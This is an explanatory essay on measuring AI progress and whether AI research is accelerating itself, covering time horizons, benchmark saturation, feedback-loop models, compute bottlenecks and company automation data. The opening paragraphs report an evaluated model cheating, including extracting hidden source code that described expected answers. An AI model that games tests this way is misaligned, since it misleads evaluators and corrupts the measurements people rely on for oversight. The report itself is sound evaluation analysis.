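A model cheats when it exploits a flaw in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's horizon depends almost entirely on how it scores these attempts.

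| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to almost two years of growth at one doubling every five months. None of the three is a good measurement, and METR calls none of them robust. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success rewards finding flaws in the test. Discarding attempts with cheating left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

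Readers cannot see any of this in a growth chart that shows a single dot for each model. They should look for the rule on cheating and check that it is the same for every dot.

### Half the time or four times in five

A model fails as often as it succeeds on tasks at its 50% horizon, which is too unreliable for most uses. METR also reports an 80% horizon. In its formula, the 80% horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, so the two horizons are further apart when the curve is shallower. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

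The 50% and 80% horizons both come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so they are not independent measurements. METR tested what would happen if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and without them it could drop more steeply.

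METR finds similar growth rates at both reliability levels, so the choice barely affects the shape of the trend. The choice matters a great deal when deciding what to delegate, because some work is worth automating only above 98 percent reliability. A METR author says that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, more than the whole current suite contains.

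### Ceilings in the test and ceilings in the technology

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it cannot separate them. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares benchmarks to instruments that are precise only over a limited range. On ARC-AGI, a model needs about 13 more points of ECI to go from 20 to 80 percent. Models have gained roughly 16 points a year since April 2024, so that takes about ten months. The same rise on WeirdML takes about 35 points, or a little over two years. A benchmark that separates current models sharply will therefore usually saturate quickly.

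Flattening scores on such a test look like the top of an S-curve. To find out whether the test or the models have reached a limit, an assessor has to give the same models a harder test. If their scores still differ on the harder test, the old test had reached its limit. The ECI does this systematically by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones through the models that took both. But there are few good scores on the newest benchmarks, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that the ECI may overestimate their difficulty.

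A real slowdown would appear as doubling times that lengthen over several model releases, on a test that still includes tasks too hard for the models. It would be detected late, because an S-curve falls to half the matching exponential only when it reaches about half its ceiling, and METR's margin of error has usually been about a factor of two in each direction. If the ceiling were a time horizon of 40 hours, the gap would reach a factor of two at around 20 hours, beyond the 16 hours that METR's current tasks can reliably measure.

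## What mutual reinforcement means and when it accelerates growth

The measured curves show how fast AI has improved, but not whether its progress feeds on itself. The popular claim that chips, cloud computing and data "reinforce one another" is about causes, and people use the phrase for three different situations. Two quantities may simply multiply together, they may drive each other and keep growth steady, or they may drive each other so strongly that growth keeps speeding up.

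### Multiplication, feedback and acceleration

If calculations per dollar grow 1.5x a year and spending on hardware grows 2.5x, total computing power grows 3.75x a year. The total grows exponentially because both factors do, and the number of times it doubles each year is the sum of theirs. This is not reinforcement, because it happens even if neither factor influences the other.

Feedback needs a causal link in each direction. Let x be an AI company's computing capacity and y its yearly revenue, and suppose that revenue buys capacity while capacity brings in revenue:

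x′ = a × y

y′ = b × x

- x′ and y′ are the amounts that x and y gain per year.
- a is the capacity that each unit of revenue adds per year.
- b is the revenue that each unit of capacity adds per year.

If a is zero, capacity stays fixed and revenue grows linearly. If both a and b are positive, capacity and revenue settle into exponential growth at a continuous rate of √(ab). If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, the rate is 0.4, or about 49 percent a year. The growth is exponential because doubling both quantities also doubles what each gains per year, which leaves the percentage unchanged. Raising a to 3.2 would increase growth to about 123 percent a year, but that rate would also be constant.

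Growth accelerates only if the quantities respond more than proportionally to each other. We can allow for this by adding exponents, so that x′ = a × y^p and y′ = b × x^q. The table shows what happens when x and y start equal and a equals b.

| p and q | p × q | Each doubling compared with the last | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.41x as long | Slower than exponential |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | Equally long | Exponential |
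| 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.71x as long | Hyperbolic |

The product of the exponents determines the shape of growth. With p at 2 and q at 0.4, the product is 0.8 and growth still slows down, so one weak link can hold back the loop even when the other is strong. Growth is exponential only when the product is exactly 1, so the fact that chips, data and AI reinforce one another is not enough to infer exponential growth.

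### When research feeds on itself

Most of the debate concerns AI that does AI research, which people often call recursive self-improvement. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for development without people. The paper behind that note avoids the term. Instead, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. They start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

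A′/A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI algorithms. If A doubles, training a model of a given ability takes half the compute.
- A′/A is the growth rate of A.
- L is research effort.
- λ is the return to effort. A value below 1 means that twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress, for example because they duplicate one another's work.
- β is how fast ideas get harder to find as A rises.
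- θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

If effort stays the same and β is above zero, progress slows, and each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the last. Steady growth requires ever more effort, and each doubling of effort then produces λ/β doublings of A. Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the return to research.

AI could supply the extra effort. If algorithms become twice as efficient on the same hardware, a company can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. L is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

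| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.23x as long | 78 months | 30 years |
| 0 | Equally long | 12 months | 10 years |
| +0.3 | 0.81x as long | 1.8 months | 4.7 years |

In the last row, the equation reaches infinity after 5.3 years. All three rows describe AI that improves itself, but in the first row its progress slows down.

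A loop too weak to accelerate can still produce a large burst of progress. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 1, algorithms have been doubling in efficiency every year, and automation suddenly gives a company ten times the research effort. Progress becomes about five times as fast (10^0.7) and then slows. When it has fallen back to one doubling a year, nearly four years later, algorithms are about 215 times as efficient as they were at the start. At the old pace, that gain would have taken nearly eight years. Someone who saw only the first year could easily mistake the burst for the start of an explosion.

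### The intelligence explosion and its critics

Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He gave a reason for research effort to rise with the level of technology, but none for λ to exceed β. Cunningham and colleagues likewise object that an ultraintelligent machine might design better machines and still run into diminishing returns or a bottleneck.

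The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise openly in *The Singularity* (2010). His version requires that a gain in intelligence bring at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence keeps rising until it meets an outside limit. But if every generation takes equally long to build, this growth is only exponential. For the growth rate to rise, the generations would have to come faster or the percentage gains would have to get larger.

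Another philosopher, David Thorstad, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that supporters have not given enough evidence for such growth. He objects that ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks slow a process even when most of it speeds up, and that physical limits eventually apply. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They add that frictions usually slow growth in finite systems long before it nears infinity, so the curve becomes S-shaped. They do not know when those frictions would start to slow automated AI research.

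The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had about four decades earlier, in the early 1970s. The same figures can still support the case for an intelligence explosion. Research effort doubled just over four times in that period, while transistor counts doubled about every two years, or roughly 20 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of output.

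*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, also estimates that the ratio of λ to β is about five for the calculations a dollar buys. Ideas for improving chips therefore got harder to find, and a fixed number of human researchers would have made slower and slower progress. But β was small enough relative to λ that progress would have accelerated if AI could have supplied all the research effort in proportion to the chips' performance.

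That is a large assumption, because chip research also uses laboratories and expensive equipment. AI would supply only the thinking, and Forethought expects a lower return when it counts only that contribution. Thorstad's objection about ideas therefore does not refute the idea of an intelligence explosion, but supporters still have to show that the return to AI research is high enough to cause one.

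### Estimates of the return to research

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate this return for AI software in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. Their best guess is that output doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of cognitive effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Epoch AI's estimates for several areas of software range from 0.8 to 3.5. The last column of the table shows what each figure would mean if AI supplied all the effort and λ were 1.

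| Estimate | Return to research | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, low | 0.4 | 2.83x as long |
| Epoch AI, low | 0.8 | 1.19x as long |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1.0 | Equally long |
| Davidson and Houlden, best guess | 1.2 | 0.89x as long |
| Epoch AI, high | 3.5 | 0.61x as long |
| Davidson and Houlden, high | 3.6 | 0.61x as long |

The threshold for acceleration is 1, so the published ranges allow anything from a rapid slowdown to an explosion. Davidson and Houlden guess that automating AI research has about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. In the Effective Altruism Forum version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, they call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation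 and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

These figures assume full automation. Under today's partial automation, whether progress can sustain its own acceleration also depends on how much research effort rises when models improve. Cunningham and colleagues take the return to research as 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3x a year. Each doubling of efficiency would then have to double research effort for progress to sustain its own acceleration. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI, so each point would have to raise effort by about 15 percent.

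They estimate that each point has recently raised effort by about 9 percent, based on Anthropic engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. A doubling of efficiency would then raise effort by a little under half. The engineers probably exaggerated the help, so 9 percent is probably too high as an average for the period. But the effect of each point has probably grown as models have improved, so the current figure could be higher than the average.

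The conclusion also depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grew 6x a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found, the return to research would be 1.6 and the threshold would fall from 15 percent to about 9 percent, which is where the recent estimate lies. If it grew 10x a year, another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, the threshold would be about 7 percent and AI progress would already have passed it.

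The slower estimate fits the ECI record better. Cunningham and colleagues' conversion implies that training compute growing 5x a year and algorithms improving 3x a year would together add about 18 points a year, close to the roughly 16 that Epoch AI has measured since 2024. If algorithms improved 10x a year, the total would be about 25. The threshold could also be higher than 15 percent. Companies have greatly increased their use of coding agents in research, and if this has made total effort grow faster than 3x a year, the return on that effort is lower than 1. The software loop is therefore probably below the threshold at present, but these data cannot establish by how much.

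### Three loops and their delays

A strong feedback loop can still take years to have much effect. Forethought distinguishes three loops by the work AI would have to take over, and roughly estimates how likely each is to accelerate on its own once AI does all of that work.

| Loop | Work that AI does | Main delay | Odds of acceleration | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
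| Software | AI research and engineering | About three months to train a leading model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Design and research at chip companies | Months to adapt factories, and many more to make new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Mining, building factories and running them, with robots | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

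The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect data on their own work. Chip design depends more on physical experiments and on specialist knowledge that engineers pass to one another. Chip production also needs advanced robots.

In the chip production loop, if robots can build more robots and everything else a chip factory needs, twice as many robots can build twice as much. This is the balanced case, in which growth is exponential, and any improvement in the robots' design would make it faster than exponential. Scarce raw materials would slow growth, though Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

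Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives only qualitative reasons for its odds, so the odds are informed judgments rather than calculations. The odds also leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

Delays can slow progress even if the software loop accelerates. In the accelerating example above, the tenth doubling takes less than two months, but training a leading model takes about three. Progress could match the equation only if training runs got shorter or each new model contained more than one doubling's worth of improvement. Companies can avoid part of the delay with fine-tuning, which takes days or weeks. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better algorithms have let experiments and training runs use less compute in the past, so the delays might shrink as AI improves.

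Doubling times could not shrink forever. Forethought puts the theoretical limit on the speed of progress at about one doubling of effective compute a day, roughly 100 times the recent pace. In one of its scenarios, a burst of software progress slows after about a thousandfold gain, and slower growth follows that relies on better chips and new factories. Measured AI progress would then accelerate, slow down, and perhaps accelerate again.

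Data can also be part of a loop. Genewein and colleagues write that AI can select or create better training data for the next generation of models, and they think this is plausibly already happening with models that reason at length before answering. A model that solves harder problems produces worked solutions to them, which can train a better model. Forethought counts such data as software, so this is part of its first loop rather than a fourth one. This is closer to mutual reinforcement than the popular story about big data, because the growth of web pages and sensor readings doesn't depend on how good AI is.

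Some gains from better data may happen only once. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this is true of filtering poor text out of a training set. Data for the later stages of training seem easier to keep expanding, and AI systems might help design the tasks used to train their successors.

Money connects all these loops. More capable AI earns more revenue or attracts more investment, which pays for chips and data, which make AI more capable. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine this economic loop with links between research fields. They find that growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns, so several loops could cause explosive growth together even if each is too weak to do so alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only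 5 percent automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years.

The simulation shows how little automation outside software might be needed to sustain an explosion. Davidson and colleagues add that bottlenecks don't change the result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but critics dispute, among other things, whether it would happen that fast.

### Whether scarce compute stops the software loop

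Researchers need to test their ideas, and in AI the tests use large amounts of compute. A company with a million AI researchers but no more chips might have more ideas than it could test. Whether this would end a software explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Careful researchers might choose better experiments or learn more from small ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ percent. Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either holds back the other. The condition for an explosion with a fixed stock of chips therefore depends on σ.

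| Labour and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | λ > β |
| In between (σ = 1) | λ × (1 − γ) > β, where γ is compute's weight in research |
| Complements (σ below 1) | β < 0, so ideas would have to get easier to find |

The last condition is very demanding. If ideas got easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers would already produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

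They estimated σ from the headcounts, wages and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In the simplest model, this gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

Their other model counts experiments close in size to the best current AI models. As those AI models grew, the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. The share of spending that went to experiments still rose, as one would expect if the companies could not easily replace them. This model gives a σ of −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

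Neither value of σ deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations from four companies, and they had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments rather than final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both values could be wrong. The second value would be affected more, because the assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

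The dispute is over how large researchers' experiments need to be. If small ones are enough, better algorithms let the same chips run more of them, as Forethought argues. If experiments have to match the size of the best models, better algorithms make both the experiments and the best models more powerful, but the number of full-size experiments that the chips can run stays the same.

Some evidence suggests that scale matters for algorithmic progress. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that the biggest efficiency gains grew with the scale of training.

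Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two quantities. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 lifts capability from 10 to 100, and raising A further has no effect. But they also offer a more hopeful explanation for the pattern, which is that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year and were looking for such algorithms. If the supply of chips stopped growing, developers might look for different algorithms.

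Even if labour and compute are complements, adding labour could speed up research greatly before reaching a limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum post with nearly the same title as Whitfill and Wu's paper, considers a moderate case in which σ is about 0.83. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The standard formula gives almost the same limit, 32, when labour and compute have equal weight. With the same formula and σ, a thousand times as much labour makes research effort about ten times as productive. If σ were 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double its productivity.

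History offers some support for the moderate case. The ratio of researchers to compute has changed by orders of magnitude without a shortage of either halting AI research, which would be surprising if the two were strong complements. This is weaker evidence about full-size experiments, because their number has changed much less than total compute.

Compute is only one possible bottleneck. AI may speed up some parts of model development but not others. If training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, training still needs about half as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause "growth spurts" that fade unless AI also begins to improve the parts it had not sped up.

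They also think AI could quickly get better at narrow skills, such as optimising algorithms, while its broader abilities improve at an ordinary pace. The software loop needs only the skills used in AI research, so it could accelerate without bringing AI much closer to matching people on most cognitive tasks, especially those whose results a computer can't check. An advanced narrow system might still discover a more efficient way of learning and so improve the broader abilities too.

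METR does not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise. An AI company could test for the compute bottleneck by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of human researchers, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If researchers and compute are strong complements, doubling only one should help very little.

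## Checking whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and improve training methods, so better AI does feed into AI research. To show that this speeds up progress, a study would have to establish three things:

1. Research output has risen. Lines of code and hours of AI use don't count, because they can grow without producing better models.
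2. AI caused the rise, rather than more staff or more compute.
3. The gain outweighs the growing difficulty of research and recurs, so that each generation of models speeds up work on the next.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the third condition as a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a new training method adds 10 points to a model's score. If the number is 0.5, the better model's help adds 5 points to its successor, that model's help adds 2.5 to the next, and the total never passes 20. If the number is 1.2, the additions are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, until rising difficulty brings the number down. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, so a year of rapid progress doesn't by itself show that the number has passed 1. The number can also pass 1 before anyone sees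 an acceleration.

Suitable data are scarce. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that most existing data come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much real research AI has automated. It proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and what share of the research budget goes to machines rather than people. Few companies publish either, so most of the evidence concerns programming.

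### Trials with programmers

Randomized experiments give the clearest evidence of whether AI tools speed up developers. In 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly selected which ones they could use AI tools for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to speed them up.

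METR (2026) ran a second experiment with some of the same developers and a newly recruited group, using late-2025 tools. The last column of the table converts the change in time into a change in speed.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
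| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the second experiment doesn't show on its own that AI helped. METR thinks it probably did. Participants had to do some work without AI, so the developers and tasks with the most to gain from it may have been left out. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as saying that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the data are "only very weak evidence" of how much. Trials like this get harder to run as AI gets more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

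Studies of ordinary work have found larger effects. A study of 802 developers (He et al., 2026) found 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. There was no corresponding rise in downloads, so it is not clear that users wanted the extra releases.

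### Why more code is not proportionally more progress

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Some of that increase may not reflect more work getting done, because AI can write longer code that does the same job, and people can split one task into several.

Even if every line of code were useful, faster coding would speed up only part of the work. This limit is called Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers with several processors. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56 percent of the old time, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast.

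| Share of time spent coding | Overall speed if coding is 8x as fast | Overall speed if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3x | 1.3x |
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x |
| 75% | 2.9x | 4x |
| 90% | 4.7x | 10x |

Anthropic has run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code, because people still did the reviewing.

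Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, has tried to model what the rise in code implies for research. Kwa reasons that if other work is a strict bottleneck and takes half the time, faster coding can at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise far exceeds that, so either much of the new code has little value or researchers are using code in place of other work, for example by testing many ideas instead of thinking longer about a few. The second would be real progress, though less than eightfold. Kwa presents the model as his own opinion and says some of his colleagues disagree.

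### Agents that do the research

An AI agent that could do a whole research project would avoid the bottleneck of human work. Agents are already good at reproducing the results of published papers. CORE-Bench tests this by giving a model a paper's code and data. The best systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the best systems saturated the test fifteen months later.

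AI agents have done less well at original research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that engineering was not the hard part.

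The companies' own tests show a similar split. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. If that result holds outside the test, models are improving at judgement too, and Kirgis and colleagues' findings may soon be out of date.

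Optimisation is the kind of research where agents should do best, because a computer can check every attempt. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot can clear the low branches quickly but may not be able to reach the high ones. An agent's early successes may therefore be a poor guide to how much more it can improve the algorithm.

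METR tested AI agents on a task where people had already found the easy improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, and 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement takes people about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model. It then let six AI models start from the record of March 2026 and spend up to $10,000, enough to pay people for an improvement of about 4 percent. The Decoder reports that the agents made only small contributions. METR considers its estimate of the human work very uncertain, since most of those hours went into ideas that failed.

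### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automation inside an AI company. Its R&D Automation Index sorts work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that AL4 work rose from under 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Claude at least collaborated closely in more than 90 percent of the work, but no area had reached AL5.

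Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so the ratings depend on both the models' judgement and what employees write down. An outside rater with access to the same records would be a useful check. Anthropic plans to give third-party evaluators access similar to its own staff's, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

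Even an accurate index would measure who does the work, not how fast the company progresses. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26 percent of staff time and now take none. Staff could then do about 1.35 times as much work (1/0.74). The actual saving on these tasks is smaller because people still supervise them, but Claude also saves time on tasks where it only collaborates. The index does not measure the net effect.

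Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for speedrun contributors, $600 would buy four hours of skilled labour. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. These figures show that the company thinks the agents are worth paying for, but they don't measure research output.

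METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about their output more directly, asking how much AI had raised the value of their work. They estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had judged their own speed in the 2025 trial.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds about 9 percent more research effort. They base this on the system card for Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. They spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Anthropic launched its coding agent, and Opus 4.8. At the threshold of 15 percent a point, the gain over those 16 points would have been more than ninefold, so the loop would have been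 too weak even if the engineers were right about their own productivity.

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely exaggerated. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier survey of the company's staff provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions poorly.

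### Algorithms and chips that AI has improved

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, provides a clearer measurement because its improvements run on real machines. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up one important calculation in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which shortened the whole training run by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign work to machines, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity.

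AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and made Gemini cheaper to train, so the feedback loop is complete, but it is weak. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they gain 1 percent about every three days. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* notes that the world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate, the stock grows by 0.7 percent in about two days. AlphaEvolve would have to find savings of this size every few days to account for the usual pace of progress, and more often to raise it.

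Amdahl's law again explains the large gap between 23 percent and 1 percent. The calculation that AlphaEvolve improved must have taken about a twentieth of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved at most about 5 percent. Cunningham and colleagues add that some algorithms are already close to a natural limit. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

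AlphaEvolve has also improved circuits for Google's chips, which Genewein and colleagues list among AI's recent achievements. This loop is slower than the software one because factories have to make the new chips first. The published savings for both loops are from 2025, and newer models may find larger ones.

### Whether more users make better models

There is little direct evidence for the loop Kelly described in 2009, in which users make a product smarter and a smarter product attracts more users. Cunningham and colleagues describe a version in which better AI brings economic growth, growth generates more data, and the data improve AI. The strength of this loop depends on how much each step responds to the one before. They found almost no estimates of what AI companies spend on data, and no direct measurement of the loop as a whole.

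The scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted gives a rough idea of how much data from more users would improve pretraining. For a model like Chinchilla, doubling all the training data would remove about 11 percent of the reducible error. If users' conversations made up a tenth of the data, doubling the number of users would add 10 percent to the total and remove less than 2 percent of that error.

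User data may matter more in the later stages of training, where developers need examples of what people want and whether an answer helped. When a programmer accepts or deletes a suggestion, the developer gets evidence of whether it helped, which web pages can't provide. But developers can get such signals without users by training a model on problems a computer can check, and companies with few customers can buy examples from specialist suppliers. A company could test the loop by training two copies of a model, one with user data and one without. If the first were better, the company would still need to show that better models bring in enough new users to repeat the gain.

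### Whether revenue pays for the next generation

The feedback loop through revenue is easier to see. A company with a better model earns more and can buy more chips for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues call this effect on individual companies self-evident. They estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing about 3x a year, with Anthropic an outlier. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks industry revenue growth has been speeding up because of Anthropic, but might slow now that Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI.

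AI revenue is growing faster than the four largest cloud companies' capital spending, which is growing about 1.8x a year, but revenue started much lower. If AI revenue were a tenth of that spending and both growth rates held, it would catch up in about four and a half years. The comparison is loose because the cloud companies also build for other customers and the AI companies have other costs.

Until then, investors cover the shortfall. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets depend more on expectations than on current revenue. Expectations can also complete the feedback loop, because each successful model makes investors more willing to fund another. But that loop can stop suddenly if a model disappoints, whereas a loop funded by revenue would slow only as customers left.

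The loop through the wider economy is much weaker. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Local opposition can also block new data centers even when there is money to build them, and it stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

### An outside measurement at Anthropic

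Each of these measurements covers part of the process. In November 2026 METR published an estimate for the whole process at one company, Anthropic. METR staff had worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with access to benchmark results for unreleased models and data on training compute and headcount, and had interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

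METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, plausibly 1.3x to 3x |
| Anthropic's index, Anthropic's models only | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
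| The same index with other reasonable methods | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| The same index with other companies' models included | 1.4x |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The financial feedback loop may have kept compute growing, but it can't have caused this acceleration by funding ever larger training runs. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's best guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. If AI caused 80 percent of a doubling, it made progress 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast.

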